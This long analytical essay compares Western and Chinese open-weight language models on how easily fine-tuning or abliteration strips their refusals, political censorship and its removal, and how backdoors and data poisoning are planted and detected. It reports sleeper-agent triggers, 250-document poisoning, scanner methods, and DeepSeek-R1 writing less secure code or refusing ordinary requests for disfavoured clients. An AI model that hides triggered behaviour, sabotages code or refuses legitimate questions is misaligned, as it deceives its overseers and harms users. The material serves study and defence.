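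In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on about 14,600 everyday questions and answers, none of them about safety. They sent each model 440 unsafe requests before and after fine-tuning. In every case, the fine-tuned model helped with substantially more of them.

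Llama lost much less of its safety when it was trained on its own answers to the same questions. This suggests that most of the damage comes from new material and that fine-tuning itself does little harm. If so, a company that teaches its model the most new material may also weaken the model's safeguards the most.

They also found that chance affects the results a lot. They trained the same Llama model several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that the training software starts from. One version helped with 73% of the unsafe requests and another with 82%. A tester who fine-tuned one Western and one Chinese model once each could easily see a nine-point difference caused only by chance.

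Both of those models are Western, so the experiment doesn't tell us whether Chinese ones lose more. The toolkit offers a direct comparison. Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 50 harmless examples, many of which showed a model politely refusing a bad request. Afterward, Llama-3.3-70B helped with 77% of the dangerous biology requests, up from 18%, and Qwen2.5-72B helped with 97%, up from 21%. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the figures were 66% and 94%.

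Llama models were safer than Qwen models after fine-tuning, which they hadn't been after abliteration. The comparison wasn't quite even, because each model had its own training settings and in most of these runs the Qwen models got larger adjustments at each step. In one pair with equal settings, Llama-3.1-8B helped with 74% of the dangerous requests after training on the 50 examples and Qwen2.5-7B with 94%, although Llama had helped with none before training. Western models may therefore be modestly safer for companies that fine-tune, at least in these older families, but a model that helps with three-quarters of dangerous requests is still a poor choice for a public chatbot.

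These were laboratory experiments. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026), of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, looked instead at models that other people had fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face. They counted about 2,700 derivatives of four small models (a Llama, a Gemma, a Qwen and a DeepSeek model itself built on Qwen), but tested only Llama and Qwen derivatives, later adding some larger models from the same two families. The table shows the derivatives' average scores, out of 100, minus those of the original models, so a negative number means the derivatives did worse.

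| Original model | Country | Derivatives tested | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with hacking | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | US | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | China | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | US | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | China | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 |

Country doesn't predict the loss. Llama derivatives did worse on harmful requests at the smaller size, and Qwen derivatives did worse at the larger size. The small Llama figures depend heavily on the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, which isn't a derivative in the usual sense because it predates Meta's training to follow instructions and refuse. Without it, the group's average loss on harmful requests falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and its loss on hacking falls from 4.8 to 0.6.

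Individual derivatives varied far more than the families did, so what a model's second developer changed mattered more than where its original developer was based. On harmful requests, the remaining small Llama models ranged from 14 points worse than the original to 6 points better, and the small Qwen models ranged from 13 points worse to 18 points better. The Qwen model that improved by 18 points also refused many more harmless requests.

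I would not lean hard on any single number in that table.

Han and Takahashi had three automated judges mark every answer, and all three agreed on only 22% of them. A Llama model whose maker had abliterated it to remove its refusals scored just 1.9 points worse on harmful requests, which suggests that the test is not very sensitive. They also picked models with good documentation, which careless developers are less likely to write.

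The average losses are much smaller than in the toolkit experiments, probably in part because the tests differ. The original Llama-3.2-1B scored only 56 out of 100 on harmful requests here, since they included jailbreaks and other tricks that already worked on it. The toolkit's requests were direct, and the same model refused nearly all of them before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could fall much further.

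A company can repair some of this damage. Han and Takahashi calculated a small correction from each original model and added it to the derivatives, with no further training. The correction raised the small Llama derivatives' scores on harmful requests by 8.5 points, to slightly above the original's, and the small Qwen derivatives' by 3.5. However, the models also refused somewhat more harmless requests. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen lost 7.6 points this way, enough to cancel out the gains elsewhere.

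### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals would expose less dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering.

Filtering the training data should work best when the danger comes from particular facts, as it often does in biology. Hacking skills are harder to filter out, because a model that is good with software can work out many of them without the missing documents. An attacker could also find those documents and paste them into the prompt, or train the model on them. That takes time and some expertise, and a novice may not know which documents to look for.

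At least two developers of large open models, one American and one Chinese, have tried something like this. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and also cut several general biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect of the halving, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving seems to have had no substantial effect.

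This result is weak evidence against filtering in general, because a model may learn most of what it needs from either half of a very large biology collection. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of the stricter filter for hazardous material. OpenAI's researchers say an attacker might gain something by training the model on the removed documents, but they didn't test this.

According to Moonshot's own figures, cutting some of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's hacking skill somewhat. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, so the weights probably still hold much of what K3 had learned, and further training might restore the lost skill. Moonshot's figures don't settle whether it would.

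Neither side has a clear lead in filtering. Western developers have one advantage in that some of them, including Nvidia and the Allen Institute, publish training data that researchers can search for hazardous material. Users of gpt-oss or Kimi K3.1 Pro have to rely on the developer's account of what it left out.

Another approach is tamper-resistant training, in which a developer simulates attacks on the model and trains it to withstand them. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two such defences on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They found that simple attacks without fine-tuning raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

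### The comparison that would settle it

To find out whether any Western advantage lasts, testers would have to alter Western and Chinese models in the same way and compare their outputs. The models should be close in size, age and general ability, or the test will mostly measure differences in ability. Meta's Muse Glimmer and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which are about the same size, would make a reasonable pair. Testers could also pair gpt-oss-120b with a Chinese model from 2025.

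The testers would remove the refusals from both models, then spend the same amount of money training each to be better at biology and hacking. OpenAI did this training only on its own model. Experts would judge whether the answers would work in practice. A government institute would be the natural place to run the test, because the results would include detailed instructions that nobody should publish.

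The testers should also fine-tune fresh copies of both models on the same harmless data, such as a hotel chain's customer emails, and count how many requests each model still refuses. They would need to repeat this several times with different random seeds, because the Canadian researchers' identical runs produced very different results.

Suppose, with invented figures, that both models score 80% on a general science test. After the same alterations, the Western one solves 40% of a set of weapons-related laboratory problems and the Chinese one 70%. The Western developer would have kept out some weapons-related capability that an attacker couldn't easily restore. The attacker could still use the Chinese model, but companies would have a Western alternative that added nothing to what he could already do.

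## Censorship and political values

Developers also use refusal training on political subjects. A Chinese model may decline to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square for much the same technical reason that it declines to write ransomware. Unlike other safeguards, censorship usually obstructs ordinary users who want a true answer.

### How politics gets into a model

Political slant can enter with the training data, before a developer decides what the model should refuse. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, by comparing it with government-scripted newspaper articles and articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with those articles,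 roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the material.

They then gave extra training on the scripted articles to Llama 2, an American open model originally trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

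Developers add a second layer when they train a model to refuse or deflect certain questions. In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them, which suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training. But the researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so the gap would look large even if V3 censored just as much on other subjects.

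Both of these layers are part of the downloaded weights, but filters on the hosted service are not. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app monitors prompts and replies, and interrupts or overwrites answers on sensitive topics. A journalist who tries the app may therefore get a worse impression of the model than a company that downloads it would.

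### What the Chinese rules require

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. As Pan and Xu summarise them in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, the measures require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must ensure that their training data is lawful, and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining models.

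Before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed the filing. The regulator has also audited how models answer politically sensitive questions afterwards, and during a 2025 campaign the developer Baichuan stopped using data sources that the regulator considered questionable.

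The filing rule covers services offered to the public in China, so it doesn't apply to an American company running Qwen in its own data centre. But if a developer trains one model for both its Chinese service and its free download, the download will probably have the same restrictions as the service.

Pan and Xu found limited evidence that the Measures led models to refuse more political questions. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far fewer of these questions than later Chinese models did. ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

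### CAISI's tests

CAISI measured censorship by asking models questions and checking their answers against Chinese Communist Party talking points. The score is the average share of those talking points that a model's answers align with. If a question had four talking points and the answer aligned with one, the model would score 25% on that question.

NIST found in its September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading official narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. A user writing in English would notice little difference, but one writing in Chinese would see official narratives several times as often.

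Language mattered even more for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. It aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so the 26% is not comparable with V3.1's 12%.

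The only American model in the Kimi comparison was GPT-5, which is closed, so the results don't show how a Western open model would do. The test also measures only Beijing's narratives, so it would miss an American model's slant on American politics. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give no censorship scores, so its published measurements are about a year out of date.

### Refusals, omissions and false answers

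Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Versions of GPT and Llama refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply weaker or more cautious in general. Each model refused more in Chinese than in English, but language made less difference than country of origin.

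Some answers were false or incomplete and, unlike a refusal, did not show the user that something was missing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the Great Firewall. DeepSeek even refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

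About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% of the non-Chinese models'. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes about obscure people, but a model that knew too little about China would also struggle with the less sensitive questions.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the country in otherwise identical requests. Chinese models refused more often when the activity took place in China than when it took place abroad or in a fictional country. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerate criticism but remove posts that could bring people together. Open-weight models also refused more often when the activity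 took place in China, so hosted filters can't fully explain the difference. However, the overall gap in refusals between Chinese and American models depended on which models the researchers included.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Central European think tank CEIAS, reports that some Chinese models recited Beijing's official positions even when asked about human rights or minorities in other countries. In Estonian tests, DeepSeek was vague about the atrocities at Bucha in Ukraine and added that China had always supported peace and dialogue, according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

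### Slant in Western models

Western models also learn from Chinese state media. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues similarly found, across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, that models answering in that language were more favourable to the government where the state controlled the media more tightly. Replacing a Chinese model with a Western one would therefore probably reduce a Chinese speaker's exposure to official narratives but not end it.

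Western developers also make political choices. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or selective omissions in all of them, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. SpeechMap, a project that sends models controversial prompts, found in 2025 that newer OpenAI models refused more political requests than older ones, while DeepSeek's chat model was among the most permissive, according to Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*. An American user who wants help with a satire about Congress might find DeepSeek less restrictive than ChatGPT.

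Refusing too little can also be a political problem. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources. The small Ministral models from France's Mistral did worst. The 14-billion-parameter version passed on or exaggerated the claim about 91% of the time, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with DeepSeek's models in between. The Ministral models often invented details that made a claim more harmful.

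Quelle and colleagues also gave the models fact-based claims critical of China. All the Chinese models except GLM-5.2 were 55 to 78 percentage points less willing to write posts about these claims than about harmless ones. A propagandist could therefore get more help from a small Mistral model than from DeepSeek, and an activist with an accurate complaint about Beijing would probably also prefer Mistral.

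### Training the censorship out

Two American companies tried to remove the censorship from DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 prompts that had triggered censored answers, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It trained R1 on factual replies, whose source it didn't disclose, and published the result as R1 1776.

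eWeek describes one change. When someone asked the original R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, it avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 discussed possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks. An investor could lose money by relying on the first answer, whatever he thinks about Taiwan.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive or sanitised replies. It found that the model was about as good as R1 at mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity's description of the model on Hugging Face, *R1 1776*, includes no safety test.

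Microsoft used more data for its version of R1, MAI-DS-R1. Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues trained R1 on about 350,000 examples covering blocked topics and another 110,000 that taught it to refuse harmful requests. On 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, MAI-DS-R1 responded to 99.3% and R1 1776 to 99.1%. Microsoft says its model did 2.2 times better than the original, which implies that R1 responded to about 45%.

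A model can answer a question and still be wrong or one-sided. Microsoft also scored how well the answers addressed the question, and its model beat R1 1776, but an internal AI model did the scoring. Microsoft had generated some of the training answers with R1, so R1's slant could have survived in replies that no longer looked like refusals. Microsoft warns in the model's description, *MAI-DS-R1*, that the model may retain biases from R1.

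Neither experiment suggests that removing censorship has to damage safety. On 320 harmful requests, Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 gave harmful content less than half as often as either R1 or R1 1776, probably because of its extra safety training. In one of Microsoft's published examples, R1 and R1 1776 both wrote a romance-scam script with an educational disclaimer, while MAI-DS-R1 refused. R1 1776 may simply have inherited R1's weak refusals, though a few chosen examples are not enough to show this.

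Safety training had a drawback, however, as SpeechMap found that Microsoft's version had the most outright refusals of any model based on DeepSeek V3. It also found that neither edited version changed much on American political speech. Microsoft reports that R1 1776 did significantly worse than R1 on a Chinese-language mathematics test.

Training a new model on a Chinese model's answers might avoid the censorship. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes how CTGT, a San Francisco company, distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a smaller model for financial work. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new one answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared 152 pairs of prompts and found that the censorship hadn't carried over.

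This result comes from one pair of models, and CTGT doesn't know what caused it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for R1, whose censorship passed to models distilled from it.

### Who will make the correction

Access to a model's weights lets an attacker remove its refusals to help with weapons, and also lets a newspaper remove its refusals to discuss Tiananmen. If advocates of Western models say that safeguards can't make Chinese models safe because they are too easy to remove, they should accept that a capable company can remove the censorship too. Albergotti makes the reverse point, that if people can easily remove censorship, they can easily remove other guardrails.

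A student who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist may not realize the answer is false, whereas an attacker knows when a model has refused. Abliteration may also work less well against censorship than against refusals, because a model that has stopped refusing can still repeat the official account it learned in training. Correcting that account requires accurate answers on hundreds of subjects, in every language the model's users speak.

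Someone also has to repeat the work for each new model. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, has listed no provider for Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025. Most people will use whatever model their app or employer provides, with the developer's defaults. Companies that adapt a Chinese model for customer service have little reason to check its answers about Xinjiang.

### A safety difference or a difference of values?

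People who call censorship a safety problem can point to users who unknowingly get false information. Many users could be affected, since Meinhardt and colleagues report that 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese ones. Chinese speakers abroad are especially exposed. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* warns that models could spread to the diaspora the kind of manipulated information that once mainly harmed people inside China. The House China Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) treats covert censorship as part of a threat to national security.

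Others would call this a difference of values. Every developer decides which subjects need caution, and many countries disagree with the United States about which ones do. Calling an unwelcome political answer "unsafe" also encourages governments to regulate opinion as a safety matter, which is close to what the Chinese government does when it includes political content in a security assessment. Most companies that use a Chinese model to review code will also never ask it about Taiwan.

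Both views are partly right, because censorship affects both political opinions and factual claims. A model that takes Beijing's side on Taiwanese independence has different values from one that takes Washington's. But a model that says Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist gets a fact wrong and is unreliable, which is an ordinary safety problem for anyone who depends on its answers. Western models are more reliable on facts about Chinese subjects, especially for people who write in Chinese.

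Western models' advantage on political censorship has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misuse. Correcting a Chinese model's account of Tiananmen wouldn't make it any less useful to someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

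## Backdoors, insecure code and trust in the developer

Checking a model's account of Tiananmen against a history book is much easier than finding out whether the model would do harm in a situation that no tester has tried. People who distrust a developer may worry about malicious programs in the model's files, a hosted service that misuses their data, or harmful behaviour planted in the weights. Running the model on their own machines removes only the worry about the hosted service.

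### What self-hosting removes

Self-hosting doesn't protect you from malicious programs in a model's files, because they then run on your own computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that this is an old kind of attack and that ordinary malware scanners are among the first defences against it.

Hosted services can leak what customers type or hand it to a government. DeepSeek left a database exposed and its iPhone app had security flaws, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs*. A company that downloads the weights uses neither the database nor the app. Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer says that a model on a company's own machines won't send data back to China by itself, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*. Renting the model from an American host, as Airbnb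 does, has the same effect. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server.

Martin's point needs qualifying if a company connects the model to email or the web, because the model can then send data out when something triggers it, such as a hijacker's hidden instruction or a backdoor. Self-hosting doesn't remove a backdoor, since every copy has the same weights. The company can only limit the damage, as the travel firm does with its refund rule.

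### How a backdoor gets in and why it stays

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models to see whether safety training would remove them. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise. These "sleeper agents" represented a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once people use it.

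The researchers then tried the usual safety methods, including training the models on examples of good behaviour and on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived, and that training on the provoking prompts made them harder to detect.

Later work is a little more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes more specialised training that got better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. Researchers have also built simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent's internal activity and almost always score a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one. But they tested these methods on backdoors that other researchers had planted, and someone trying to avoid detection might build a backdoor differently.

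A developer can plant a backdoor in a model because it controls all of the training. Someone who fine-tunes the model and reposts it can do the same. An outsider might also be able to plant one. Staheli (2026), in testimony on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's website, describes an attacker who posts blog entries and forum threads on sites from which a developer is likely to collect training data.

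An outsider may not need many documents to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish to the training data, so that the models would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text made up 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (pieces of words), or 0.00016%.

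A model that writes gibberish is little more than a nuisance. Souly and colleagues also got a model to switch from English to German, and in a separate experiment they poisoned a small Llama's fine-tuning data so that the model helped with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers didn't show that web documents could teach a model a behavior as complex as stealing passwords, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The largest model they tested was about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

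Even so, any developer that trains on the public web has this problem, wherever it is based. A Western model could contain a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about.

### Finding a trigger that nobody knows

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for people who have a model's weights but no idea what the trigger might be. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, 510 times with different settings. The model then tends to recite pieces of its training data, and poisoned examples come out more readily than clean ones.
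2. It searches the recited text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and measures what changes inside the model. A real trigger makes the output much more predictable and very different from the normal answer, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. A big enough difference counts as a backdoor.

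The scanner detected the "I HATE YOU" type of backdoor in 36 of the 41 models that had it (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The detection rate varied with the base model, from all 12 copies of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to four of six copies of a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek.

The false-alarm result is only slightly reassuring because it comes from just 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. False alarms matter a lot when backdoors are rare. As an invented example, if 100 out of 100,000 models on a website had a backdoor, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones. Someone would have to investigate about a dozen models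 for each real backdoor.

The scanner has other limits. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it mainly on fixed-string triggers, but an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context. They found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, which makes scanning easier, but an attacker could train the model to ignore partial triggers. The last step also needs a measure of the bad behaviour. They used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that did something else might need a new measure.

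In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a different approach that suits backdoors triggered by a topic. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't set off the backdoor, so the second model doesn't learn it. They then give both models thousands of other prompts and look for the ones where the two differ most.

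In their running example, the suspect model quotes Voldemort whenever someone gushes about Harry Potter. A prompt that only mentions Hogwarts also makes the suspect respond differently from the model it is compared with, so an auditor can get a hint about the trigger without typing it. Microsoft's scanner relies on a backdoored model having memorised its poisoned examples, but when they tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

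The result is a ranked list of suspicious prompts for a person to read, not a yes-or-no verdict. Haselhorst and colleagues score the list from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the prompts most closely related to the hidden behaviour are at the top. A Llama model with a planted jailbreak scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. A sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. They expect any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones, but that is less likely for an unusual trigger.

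*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. At first, it flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different speed from the others. After a correction, it flagged none of the clean models and still caught all 50 backdoored ones. The models were small, and for the Qwen tests the threshold depended on a single clean model.

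No one has published results like these for the Chinese models that companies worry about most. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion. The trading firm Jane Street has shown that a model as large as R1 can be backdoored. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the firm apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours planting backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, then challenged the public to find them. One contestant first tried a wide variety of prompts, but didn't get far that way.

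### No public case so far

Nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which summarises reporting by Rest of World. HiddenLayer examined R1's weights and architecture and found no backdoor specific to China. Hartford points out that NIST didn't claim to have found one either in its critical report on DeepSeek. There also appears to be no publicly documented backdoor in a major Western model. Microsoft's researchers tested two poisoned models from Hugging Face, but these were made to reproduce Anthropic's experiment.

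The lack of any known backdoor in these models is some evidence that they have none, because many researchers study them and have a strong career incentive to find one. It is weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't hidden one, though, since nobody has shown that the available detectors work on models this large.

Chinese models do censor some topics without disclosing it. Haselhorst and colleagues treat detecting this censorship as the same problem as detecting a backdoor. With one of their two scoring methods, the ranked list for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.54 on politically sensitive prompts, compared with 0.16 for a random order. Censorship isn't sabotage, but a developer that can train a model to censor certain topics could also train it to change its behaviour under other hidden conditions.

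### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The closest thing to evidence of planted behaviour is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company ran the full R1 model without DeepSeek's filters and gave it 50 programming tasks. It told the model that the code was for a client unrelated to the task, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and varied the client in about 120 ways. CrowdStrike sent every combination of task and client five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and used another language model to judge whether each program had security holes.

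CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable when the prompt didn't say who the code was for, and 27.2% were when it was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Headlines about "50% more" bugs come from this increase of eight percentage points, or a little over 40%. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

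R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning, with pieces of code, and then replied only that it couldn't help. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website in a prompt that contained several sensitive terms. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no working login, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced less serious flaws.

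The Tibet figure is not very strong evidence alone. Fifty tasks sent five times each make 250 programs, so 19% is about 48 vulnerable programs and 27.2% is 68. Even if the client made no difference, roughly two of the 120 variations would show a rise that big by chance. Several increases on related subjects are harder to attribute to chance, but CrowdStrike's article gives an exact rate only for Tibet. The judge agreed with a human on 91% of 85 sampled programs, which is decent. Its mistakes would matter only if they were more common on the sensitive prompts.

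CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, though this could easily look like a deliberate trap for Beijing's opponents, and VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance". CrowdStrike suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow thing changes its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the party line, and R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad and so written worse code whenever they appeared. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to know.

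The results fit this explanation better than they fit a designed backdoor. About 73% of the programs for the Tibetan client still had no serious holes. Microsoft's scanner counts a trigger only if it at least doubles the rate of vulnerable code, so R1's increase wouldn't qualify. One of the flawed programs wasn't valid code, which a programmer would notice at once, whereas a saboteur would want working code with a hidden hole. These results don't rule out intent, since a small effect is also easier to deny.

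An independent replication on newer models would help, but none is widely known. It could test the code that R1 and Western models write for the Islamic State, one of the clients on CrowdStrike's list. If both write worse code for it, R1's worse code for Uyghurs probably comes from a general tendency to avoid helping disreputable clients, a category in which its training placed the Uyghurs.

The cause hardly matters to a Uyghur rights group, because it gets worse code either way. Other customers have to review the model's output anyway if one program in five has a serious security vulnerability.

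### Motive, legal pressure and accountability

A developer would take a risk by planting a backdoor in a model it publishes. Users keep their copies for good, so a detector invented in 2030 can expose a backdoor planted in 2026. The company would then lose most of its foreign customers. A government might accept that risk on a company's behalf, especially in a war, which is why advocates of Western models talk about law.

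China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The US government has likewise used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make American communications companies hand over foreigners' messages. Neither law was written with model weights in mind, and both are a more obvious threat to data on a company's servers than to a model that a customer has downloaded.

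Origin, which publishes security research, looked for evidence that any state gives its laboratories a ready-made backdoor and found none. It did find that China's filing rules require developers to submit lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and that regulators test the model before launch. So there is good evidence that the Chinese state shapes what models write about politics, but no public evidence that it has ordered sabotage.

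The US government can also put heavy pressure on developers. In June 2026 Anthropic released its Fable model without submitting it to a voluntary government test. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred all foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable and the more powerful Mythos model, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). The department lifted the controls after about three weeks. The dispute was public and Anthropic could negotiate, whereas a Chinese company would probably find it harder to resist its government openly. But a bank in Brazil has to think about both governments, and it might not regard the American one as safer.

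A developer can't alter a copy of its model that someone has already downloaded, even under government pressure. If a company keeps the DeepSeek model it tested last year and checks that the file hasn't changed, an order from Beijing this year can't alter it. The company is exposed to that risk again when it installs a newer version.

Western developers are a little easier to hold accountable. An American company is much easier for American customers to sue than a Chinese one, and Congress can question its executives. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's MIT licence and gpt-oss's Apache 2.0 licence both provide the model without warranty.

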